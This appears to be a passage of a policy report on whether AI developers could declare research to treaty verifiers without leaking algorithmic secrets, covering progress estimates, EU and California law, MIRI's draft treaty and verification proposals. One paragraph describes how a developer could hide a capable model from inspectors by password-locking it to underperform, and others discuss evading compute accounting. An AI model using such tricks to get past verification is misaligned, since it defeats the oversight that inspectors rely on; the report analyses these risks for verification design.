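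The idea was also only the start of the work. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model. By that account, 18 months of progress came from scaling up reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. A competitor who knew the idea in September 2024 would still have had to pay for that training.

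### How much is one idea worth?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues made the standard historical estimate in 2024. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula of this form:

*L* = *A*e^(−*at*)/*N*^α + *B*e^(−*bt*)/*D*^β

*L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is its size, *D* is the amount of training data and *t* is time in years. The constants *a* and *b* measure how quickly better methods make a model and dataset of a given size more effective. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold gain each year.

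In the same study, the transformer alone accounted for a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This one idea gave the equivalent of nearly two years of average progress. The interval is wide because developers adopted the transformer just as they began to train much larger models, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Some newer estimates are higher but even less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used three families of Meta models to estimate how capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their central estimate was a sixfold yearly gain, but the results ranged from no gain to a 50-fold gain, largely because the estimates differed between the three families.

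*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly followers can reduce the training compute needed to match a capability. It tracks the least training compute that had been enough to reach each benchmark score. The median gain was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for individual score levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests the method is fragile. A commenter objected that two inefficient models drove the result. When the author removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44.

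Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed this literature for Epoch AI. He accepted that his 2024 paper had wrongly treated all laboratories as equally good at any given time, and that true growth could therefore be up to nine times slower than he had estimated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a growth range of two- to sixfold a year.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly gain | Range |
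|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.8–5.3× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach a score, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60×; the author expects 20× | 2–200× (author's 80% interval) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement after reviewing the evidence | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to the compute of 2023 | 2.1× | Sensitive to the extrapolation |
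| Patel and Han | Small models with recipes and data from 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× (one standard deviation) |

The rows measure different things, so they do not need to agree. The 2024 estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, which MIRI's figures include. MIRI's figures also include cases in which a follower trained its model on the outputs of a leader's stronger model, and so may not have needed to know the leader's method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar complaint about three older estimates that seem to confirm one another, because two of them concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

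A yearly average also doesn't show whether progress comes from a few big ideas or many small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing modern improvements from small models one at a time. Most saved less than half of the compute. The combined gain over an LSTM was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

The gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer, by contrast, grew with scale. It was about eightfold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and estimated a 352-fold gain from the early transformer. On a logarithmic scale, that gain and the gain from DeepMind's rule for balancing model size and data together made up 88% of the progress they could reconstruct.

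If this is right, the same sentence is far more useful to a company with a large data centre than to a university group. But the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and Ho points out that the projection extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The balance between the two ideas also depends on which balancing rule developers followed, and for many models no outsider knows which rule that was.

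Better data may matter more than better models. Patel and Han found that data improvements between 2019 and 2025 yielded a 12-fold gain in efficiency, compared with 3.7-fold for model improvements. Much of the gain from data came from filtering web pages, a simple idea that takes work because many filters have to be tried. They warn that data quality may matter less in larger models, and that the main benefit of better model designs may have been to make large training runs possible.

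A few very valuable algorithmic secrets are therefore single ideas, but most advances are small or depend on a lot of routine work. Developers may not be able to tell which kind they have. Gundlach and colleagues note that an idea whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in a small test. A company that declared its research early could disclose a very valuable idea in one sentence while believing it to be worth little.

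### What a hint saves a rival

A simple model shows how a vague hint can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a rival has a list of *N* research directions, exactly one of which works, and no reason to prefer any of them. It tests them one at a time at a cost of *c* per trial. The working direction is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the expected number of trials is

(1 + 2 + … + *N*)/*N* = (*N* + 1)/2

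If a declaration names a family of *k* directions that includes the right one, the expected number falls to (*k* + 1)/2, which saves the rival *c*(*N* − *k*)/2 on average.

In an example with invented numbers, a competitor is searching 40 research directions for the one that works, at a cost of $2 million per trial. If a declaration reveals only that the method belongs to a particular family of four directions, the expected number of trials falls from 20.5 to 2.5 and the expected cost from $41 million to $5 million, saving the competitor $36 million.

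In practice, some directions are more likely to work than others, so a hint is worth more if it points to a family the rival had planned to try last. Trials can also mislead. A rival that tested a scale-dependent idea in a small model might wrongly rule it out, and a hint that led it to retest the idea would be worth more than the formula suggests.

A rival with enough money could run all 40 trials at once. The hint would then save it $72 million but hardly any time. A smaller rival that had to run the trials one at a time would save time as well. If each trial took two weeks, its average search would shrink from 41 weeks to five.

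### Why "objective met" can reveal more than the topic

So far we have assumed that the rival knows one of the directions works. Often it would not know this, and then news that someone has succeeded can matter more than any hint about the method. Nuclear research declarations include such news, because they report how far researchers have met their objectives.

Suppose a working method would earn the rival $200 million, but the rival sees only a 20% chance that any of the 40 directions works. The first trial has a 0.5% chance of success, so it is worth $1 million on average but costs $2 million. The chance rises slightly with each failure because fewer directions remain, but even the last trial would be worth only about $1.2 million, so a rival that cares only about expected profit would never start.

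If the rival then reads that a competitor has met the same objective, it knows that one direction works. It can expect to spend $41 million to earn $200 million. The table compares this news with a hint about the family, both for a rival that doubted success and for one that already thought it 90% likely. The figures are the rival's expected profit in millions of dollars.

| What the rival learns | Doubtful rival (20%) | Confident rival (90%) |
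|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 (does not start) | 135.1 |
| The family of four, but not whether anything works | 32.6 | 174.7 |
| That a competitor succeeded, but not how | 159 | 159 |
| Both | 195 | 195 |

A doubtful rival learns almost five times as much from the news of success as from the family, while a confident rival learns more from the family because the news only confirms what it believed. Reporting success therefore reveals the most when a result surprises the field, which is also when a verifier would most want to know about it.

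News of failure reveals much less in this model. Suppose a declaration showed that one of the 40 directions did not work. A rival that knew one of the others did work would save half a trial on average, or $1 million. It would save more if researchers in the field had thought the failed direction the most likely to work.

Once one project reaches a new level of capability, others know that it is possible and try to follow, which MIRI's analysis calls a "proof-of-concept effect". OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave competitors both kinds of information in the table by reporting success and naming reinforcement learning. But OpenAI was releasing a product, so anyone who used it could see that it worked. A declaration would do more harm if it reported success while the system was still secret.

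### What a sentence leaves out

The model includes only the cost of discovery, so it exaggerates what a hint is worth. Suppose the rival must spend another $150 million on engineering and a full-scale training run after finding the right direction. The family hint still saves $36 million, but that cuts the total cost by only 19%, from $191 million to $155 million.

A rival with little compute also has less to gain from an idea, so it needs a more specific leak than a rich rival does to make a search worthwhile. If a working method would earn it only $30 million, knowing for certain that someone had succeeded would not justify a search that costs $41 million on average. The family hint would justify the search, because it cuts that cost to $5 million.

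People carry much of the knowledge that a short description leaves out. In a treaty proposal from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. When one of them changes jobs, the new employer gets someone who remembers which experiments failed and which settings worked. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several OpenAI researchers who had worked on reasoning models. Hiring them cost much more than a one-sentence summary of their work would have, so Meta evidently wanted more than the ideas, though it was also paying for their future work.

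Recent legal disputes also concern more than single ideas. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain source code and knowledge of how to build data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it.

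These cases show that companies consider engineering details worth protecting, but the cases can't show that ideas are worth less. A company can trace copied files, but it would struggle to prove that a former employee passed on an idea in conversation. We therefore learn little from lawsuits about the kind of leak a short declaration might cause.

Companies also withhold facts that are far less specific than a method. MIRI's analysis had to leave out o1 and other closed models because no good estimate of their training compute was available. Ho could not calculate a trend for training after the main run because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. Some of this silence may be habit or caution, but it suggests that companies would resist even declarations that contained no algorithmic insight.

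### A nuclear secret of one idea

Nuclear work has had secrets of this kind too. American physicists had thought about a hydrogen bomb since the early 1940s, but they had no workable design for a powerful one until Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller conceived the staged design in early 1951. The United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union followed in 1955, Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968.

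France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 but didn't successfully test a hydrogen bomb until 1968. According to Pierre Billaud, a physicist in the French programme, a British scientist let the French know in 1967 that one of the ideas they were already considering was right. If his account is accurate, the French had the idea but lacked confirmation, much like the rival in the search model. But Billaud was recalling these events decades later, and a programme with that many physicists might soon have settled the question itself.

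But knowing the idea was never enough to build the weapon. A country also needs nuclear material, a working atomic bomb and years of specialised engineering. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the design, and dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Since then only India and North Korea have joined the countries that claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb, and both had already tested simpler nuclear weapons.

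The need for compute protects some AI secrets in a similar way, but less well, because many companies already own the chips. In 2024, OpenAI's rivals had most of what they needed to act on the news about o1, whereas most governments that learned the principle of the hydrogen bomb in 1979 had no means of using it.

The Additional Protocol covers research on the nuclear fuel cycle, not on weapons, so it has also never applied to a secret like the staged design. The IAEA's experience shows that short declarations can protect know-how about centrifuges and lasers, but it does not show whether they could protect a secret that is mainly one idea.

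## What do AI laws and treaty proposals already ask developers to declare?

The European Union (EU) and California require developers to describe their models and how they manage risks, mostly around the time of release, but let them keep their methods out of public view. The main AI laws in force do not require developers to declare research projects as states declare nuclear ones. AI treaty proposals go much further. Several would require developers to show their training code to a verifier, and one would also require researchers to report dangerous ideas they discover by accident.

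### The European Union's summary of training data

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under Article 53, a company that puts such a model on the European market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Under the Act's introductory text, the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

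Under a template the European Commission published in July 2025, a company gives the amount of training data for each medium, such as text or images, as a broad range. The middle range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so two companies that tick it could differ by a factor of 10,000. The company also names the large public datasets it used. If it collected web pages itself, it lists the top 10% of sites by amount of content, although smaller companies can list fewer. If it bought licences from publishers or other rightsholders, it only has to state that it has them and which media they cover.

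A competitor therefore learns where much of the data came from, but not how the company filtered it for quality. Keeping the filtering private protects most of the work behind a good dataset, but it doesn't help a company whose secret is where it got the data. A list of websites could sometimes reveal as much as OpenAI's description of GPT-2's training data did.

A coalition of European rightsholders' organisations complained in July 2025 that the texts implementing the EU's AI Act did not protect them properly. An author can't use the summary to find out whether a company trained on a particular book, because the template does not require a list of individual works. Google agreed the same month to sign the EU's code of practice, but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

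The summary mainly helps people enforce copyright. It would be of little use to an inspector checking whether a company had found a cheaper way to train models.

### What EU officials can read

Article 53 also requires the company to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the compute used, which goes well beyond what a nuclear research declaration covers.

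The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for this documentation. The form recommends about 20 words on the model's architecture, 400 on the training process and 200 on why the company made its main choices. Ruritania's entry on its laser project was about 75 words long. Length is a poor guide to how much a company reveals. The form's example of a training description names a standard optimisation procedure and two familiar stages of training, which would teach a competitor nothing. The question about why the company made its choices is more sensitive, because an honest answer could include the experiments that showed a method works.

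The AI Office sees the file only if it asks, and its request must state a legal basis and a purpose. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version. For example, they get a range for the number of parameters instead of a figure.

The code goes further for models that could pose large-scale risks, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the time of release, the developer sends the AI Office a report that describes the model's architecture and training method at a high level and explains how they differ from those of the developer's earlier models. A new algorithmic insight is most likely to appear in that explanation. The developer can remove sensitive commercial information from any version of the report it publishes.

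Article 78 of the Act requires officials, and anyone else who helps to apply it, to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the information they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. These rules resemble the IAEA's, but the risk is different because the Commission does not train rival models, whereas a treaty verifier might employ citizens of countries that do.

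Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can choose another way to show that they do. Outsiders can't tell whether the confidential files contain real insights or textbook answers. The Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce these duties until August 2026, so there has been little time to test them.

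Most importantly for research declarations, the EU AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. The main exception is that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. They usually know this before training ends, because they have to plan for so much compute. The notification discloses that a project exists and how large it is, but not its method, so it is the closest thing in EU law to a coarse declaration. However, it would not cover a new idea that a team was still testing on a small model.

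### California's marked redactions

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must also publish its intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments, but they do not have to describe how they trained it.

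A developer can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years. This avoids a problem with the American nuclear declaration, in which the IAEA can't tell an excluded project from one that doesn't exist. But a marked redaction can also leak information. If a company removed a passage about training efficiency as a trade secret, competitors would learn that it had something there to protect.

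SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Officials could learn from them that a powerful model was speeding up research inside a company. But the summaries concern what the model might do, so a developer could write one without mentioning its current projects.

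In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make this specific accusation by comparing published documents, without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

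Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Unlike SB 53, it has no provision for redactions. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. The case shows that developers may fight even a summary if they cannot withhold part of it, though a company in court has reason to exaggerate the value of its secrets.

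### The American reporting rule of 2024

The US government once came close to requiring regular declarations of AI development. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also compiles the US nuclear declaration, proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. Companies with very large computing clusters would also have had to report.

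The bureau intended to ask companies about their current and planned training, their protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their safety test results. It would have kept the answers confidential. It expected no more than 15 companies to cross the thresholds at first.

The six-month horizon would have given officials notice before a large training run began, whereas a new project can go undeclared for more than 16 months under the nuclear protocol. The rule would still not have covered small experiments. The bureau planned to settle the exact questions later, so its proposal doesn't show how much companies would have had to write about their methods.

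The rule was based on an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never issued a final rule.

### MIRI's restrictions on research

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues propose to limit training compute. They also propose to restrict research because, they argue, better algorithms would let developers do more with the compute they were still allowed. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

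Article VIII of the draft covers research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on training methods that would help developers avoid monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted unless it advances general abilities. An international office, the Research Controls division, would classify restricted research as banned or controlled. Governments would have to prevent banned research. They would also have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review.

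The draft's provisions on controlled research are its closest equivalent to a nuclear research declaration. But Article VIII sets no standard of detail comparable to a "general description", so the division might request anything from a paragraph to a laboratory's full records. The division would also answer researchers' questions about which work is restricted, but someone with a new idea for training models could hardly get a useful answer without explaining it.

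Researchers would also have to report restricted discoveries that they made by accident. Article IX requires each government to set up secure infrastructure for "reporting and containment" of such discoveries and to share the reports with the Research Controls division. Suppose a team that develops software for reading medical scans finds a trick that makes every kind of model ten times cheaper to train. If the team reported only "a more efficient training method", officials could not judge the danger or recognise the trick elsewhere, so a useful report would have to describe the trick itself.

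Every member state would have a representative in the division that received this report. Article X would also require the agreement's technical body, which includes the division, to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. A report meant to keep a dangerous idea from spreading would therefore give that idea to the two governments best able to use it.

Other parts of the draft are meant to protect secrets. Reports on interviews and audits should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Scher and colleagues also suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence agencies that nobody may pass on information without permission from the agency that supplied it, but this is hard to reconcile with Article X.

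There is a case for telling both governments. If they learn of an idea at the same time, neither gains a lead over the other, and each knows what to look for when it checks the other's training runs. But if the agreement collapsed, both would hold the most dangerous ideas reported under it, while the country where a discovery was made might have gained nothing.

### Interviews, auditors and approved methods

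Inspecting data centres would not be enough to enforce the research ban. The draft exempts clusters with no more computing power than 16 H100 chips from monitoring, and that much power would have been enough to develop many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or are working on related ones, and track where they are employed. The two countries would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

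The draft's notes estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to the most advanced work. Tracking many of them seems feasible, but the notes acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape attention. The notes cite Additional Protocol visits as a precedent for interviews, although the protocol's list of permitted activities does not include them.

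An interviewer can keep asking until the answer is complete, and may pick up some tacit knowledge that a written summary would leave out. The draft allows the researcher's own government to supervise the interview, but this is meant to prevent misconduct, and a supervisor would find it hard to undo a disclosure. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues warn that the trade-off between transparency and security is much more severe for checks based on personnel than for checks based on hardware. They doubt that personnel-based checks suit rules that involve sensitive information.

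That objection is weaker under a ban, because a company could not profit from a new method it was forbidden to use. But companies could still run their existing models, and the methods behind those models would remain valuable.

The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of MIRI's proposal. Under *Article IX* of that version, an international agency's staff would conduct the interviews and audits. This is closer to the IAEA's role, and to the third party that Coe and Vaynman recommend. But the agency could also monitor researchers' whereabouts, and reports of accidental discoveries would still go to the Research Controls division.

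MIRI's draft relies on a list of approved training techniques. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, with some exceptions. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would have to give international staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only approved techniques, and both would have to give written permission. They could not remove data or storage devices from the site.

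If a company follows a list of this kind and uses only widely known methods, its code contains few algorithmic secrets, and an unfamiliar technique is a sign of forbidden research. The difficult case is a company that had an unpublished method before the agreement began, because it would have to either reveal the method to get it approved or stop using it in monitored runs.

### Proposals that would show the code mainly to machines

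Harack et al. and the RAND working paper on AI verification focus on large-scale computing rather than research. Both also call for full technical details, with measures intended to keep people from reading them.

| Proposal | What the developer or state declares | Who or what examines the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training code, data and expected compute for medium-sized runs | International staff, and inspectors from the United States and China |
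| Harack and colleagues | A training plan with the data, algorithm and settings | Mostly automated checks, with people reading code only sparingly |
| Baker and colleagues | Ownership of large computing clusters and their use, including model weights, data and code | Secure computers that release little more than the result of a test |

Harack and colleagues define a complete training plan as one that should let someone else reproduce the model, which makes it the opposite of a coarse declaration. They suggest that an incomplete plan, such as one with the data but not the algorithm, might be enough for some rules and easier for states to accept. They leave the idea for others to explore.

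They also explain the risk of not showing a verifier the algorithm, which they call plausibly the most sensitive item in a declaration. A developer could cheat by writing code that makes a model perform badly unless the user enters a password. If the developer also had a secret method that made the model unusually good, the model would appear permitted in tests, but the developer would have a far more capable one. An inspector with only a short description of the project would probably not notice.

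One proposed remedy is a registry of each algorithm's coded fingerprint and owner. A domestic regulator would read the full code and publish only its judgement on whether the algorithm followed the rules. This would keep the code from foreign governments, but they would have to trust a regulator that might want to protect its own country's companies. The proposal relies partly on reputation, since a regulator would lose credibility if it were found to have approved a forbidden algorithm.

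The registry could also delay disclosure instead of preventing it. Developers might have to publish an algorithm a few years after registering it, or sooner if they wanted to use it in a very large model. They would lose little by publishing years later if rivals would have caught up by then anyway, as DeepSeek did with o1. But publication would give the method to countries outside the agreement.

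Baker and colleagues separate ownership declarations, which cover who owns large computing clusters, from use declarations, which cover what the owners do with them. They consider ownership much less sensitive than use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Use declarations would contain an AI company's core intellectual property, so the company would submit them through technology designed to keep them confidential, which depends on systems that nobody has fully built or tested.

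In the 2024 MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argued that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace verification technology that was not ready. That would make an agreement possible sooner, but it would bring inspectors closer to developers' secrets. According to Harack and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart also explored ways of arranging hardware so that forbidden work would cost about 100 times as much. A verifier could check such an arrangement without learning anything about the algorithm, but the arrangement would hamper some legitimate work and would not reveal research on small models.

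### Commitments made in 2026

The main AI safety commitments that companies and governments made in 2026, including the Paris declaration, do not require anyone to describe research to an outside verifier. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed in September, concerns how companies supervise themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of supervision: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board.

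An auditor might need to learn about unreleased research to do this work. But the reports go to the company's own board committee, and the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. The accord is also voluntary, and even if every company followed it fully, another country would learn nothing about their research from it.

Anthropic went further in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to a report that month by the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could learn far more than a declaration would reveal, including which projects a laboratory's staff don't mention. But the pledges concern access, and do not by themselves require either company to give anyone a list of its research.

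The new dialogue between the United States and China is mainly about risks and incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Countries can share testing practices without revealing how a company trained its model. When the White House announced the planned channel for incident warnings in September, it did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

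In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo argues that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. He adds that the channel's survival would depend on how it protects sensitive information. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, says the incidents it might cover include accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. A warning about such an accident would probably have to mention what the researchers were working on, so the other government would learn about the project, but only after something had gone wrong.

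## What would a coarse AI research declaration say, and what would it miss?

A short AI declaration modelled on the nuclear one could help to enforce a limit on training compute, but it could not enforce a ban on particular research. Most of the nuclear form is easy to adapt, but it is harder to adapt the entries for the project's subject, its status and who does the work, since AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now do much of the research at leading companies.

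### The nuclear form with AI fields

No treaty body has drafted such a form, so the version below is an illustration. The first six fields come from the IAEA's form, and the last three are possible additions for an AI version.

| Field | What the developer writes | What a verifier gains | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The company, university or agency doing the work | Someone to question | Little about a famous developer, more about one working in secret |
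| Place | The team's address and every data centre it uses | Sites to visit, and chips to compare with the entry | Targets for spying or sabotage |
| Broad subject | One or more categories from a fixed list | A way to pick out projects that matter to the agreement | Little from a wide category, a lot from a narrow one |
| Purpose | What the result is for | A first idea of whether the project could improve general-purpose models | Product plans |
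| Status | Started, continuing or stopped, with dates | Changes to ask about | Which projects survive, and much more if the form also asks about success |
| Partners | Outside organisations and their countries | Another declaration to compare | Alliances and suppliers |
| Compute | The year's total and the largest single run, each within a factor of ten | A figure to check against chips and electricity use | How far the developer has scaled up the idea |
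| Staff | The number of people | How many people there are to interview | The developer's priorities |
| AI agents | How much of the work agents lead, and how much compute they can use without asking | Whether people still direct the project | How far the developer has automated its research |

The list of subjects would need careful drafting. An AI list might include training data, model design, the main training run, later training, running finished models, and chips. If OpenAI had ticked a box for "reinforcement learning" in mid-2024, competitors would have learned much of what they learned from the o1 announcement that September. A box for "later training" would have helped them far less. Even a broad category reveals something. In the earlier search-cost example, a category that narrowed the rival's search from 40 directions to 20 would save it $20 million. A box for "other" would be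 risky too, because ticking it would show that the developer had found something outside the known categories.

Because news of success can help a rival so much, an AI form could omit the IAEA's question about whether a project has met its objectives, or let the developer answer it two years late. But the compute field would still reveal some of that information. If a developer tests an idea at 10²¹ FLOP one year and at 10²⁴ the next, the first results were evidently promising, and the increase would be visible even when compute is reported only to within a factor of ten.

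If an AI declaration followed the IAEA's rule of one entry per location, a very large training run spread over many data centres could appear as several modest-looking entries. The form should therefore also give the total for the whole project.

### One project at three levels of detail

The invented company described earlier, whose model spends fewer operations on words that are easy to predict, is called Larkfield here. It is based in Ruritania, the IAEA's imaginary country. The three entries below illustrate how it might declare the same project.

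> A minimal entry for a fictional company might read: "Larkfield AI (8 Canal Street, Pointsmore, Ruritania) conducts experiments on training methods for language models in hall 2 of the Dembigh data centre. Its compute for 2026 is 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP in total, with 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP for the largest run."

> An illustrative nuclear-style entry would read as above, with the following description: "Efficient Training, Phase I (Project LF-26-04) is privately funded and operates under a state licence. Five researchers, with AI agents writing most of the code, are studying whether a language model can reach a given accuracy with less training compute. The objective is to halve the compute. Tests on small models are in progress and should end in June 2027. The intended application is the company's next general-purpose model. The project has no partners."

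> An illustrative method entry would repeat the entry above and add one sentence: "The model first estimates how hard each word is to predict, then skips part of its usual calculation on the easy ones."

A rival learns from the minimal entry that Larkfield is testing training methods on a small scale, which the rival could have guessed. The nuclear-style entry adds the target and shows that Larkfield still hopes to reach it. Almost everything useful to a rival is in the 23 words that describe the method.

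The verifier already benefits from the less detailed entries. It can use the minimal entry to check the place and the compute. The nuclear-style entry also shows that the result would go into a general-purpose model, which may determine whether an agreement covers the project. If the entry included the method, an expert could also judge whether a halving is plausible and whether the method would work in other companies' models.

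### A large training run in a declared data centre

Suppose Larkfield's tests succeed and it trains a large model in a declared data centre with 10,000 H100 chips. The minimal entry is almost enough here, because the site is hard to hide and inspectors can compare the declared compute with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did. A verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

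The margin for error in accounting for chip time is small. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, 10,000 H100s could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is 1.3% of that. If the operator could account for 95% of the chips' time, the other 5% would still be enough for a run almost four times the limit.

A verifier could check an entry in the register by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results. The verifier would need the code and data, so the check could reveal the method that the entry left out. Scher and Thiergart want such checks done in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

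The nuclear-style entry also includes the model's purpose. Naming the method would not change the arithmetic, but an inspector who knew it could expect a more capable model than they would from the compute alone.

Yearly updates would be too slow for any of these entries. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for one kind of training fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. A verifier reading Astra's entry alone would have seen a steep fall, although total use had hardly changed. The form should therefore record compute by data centre as well as by project.

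### A small team with a cheap idea

Larkfield's project is easy to overlook while it is small. If entries were minimal, a verifier would see one small project on training methods among perhaps hundreds. The nuclear-style entry wouldn't make it stand out either, because most of the other teams would also like to halve their compute. The method entry gives an expert something to assess, but it may be too early for either Larkfield or the expert to know whether the idea will matter.

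If research had to be declared only above a certain amount of compute, the declaration might omit the original transformer experiments entirely. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the draft's threshold for monitoring training. At that speed, the same chips would need about 42 minutes for the roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that Barnett estimates for the transformer experiments. A threshold low enough to cover those experiments would also cover many student projects.

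A verifier could not rely on finding the chips instead. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A coarse entry still identifies a team that the verifier can ask about. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for verifying a wide range of claims. An employee who has seen the declaration can notice when the team's work departs from it. But if someone on a team of five reported the discrepancy, the employer would have few suspects.

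### A truthful entry that nobody can classify

Larkfield could also describe its project as "research on more efficient language models". That is true, but it could refer to training models with less compute or to running finished models with less compute. An agreement might restrict only the research on training.

The minimal entry can easily have this problem, because its category may be as broad as "machine learning". The nuclear-style entry should do better. An AI version of the IAEA's test for basic science could be whether success would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train.

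A nuclear chemistry team can usually answer from what it plans to use the result for. An AI team's honest answer in January could be wrong by June if, like the medical-scan developers in the earlier example, the team happened to find a technique that works on every kind of model. The form would need to require the team to correct its answer as soon as it learned the answer was wrong.

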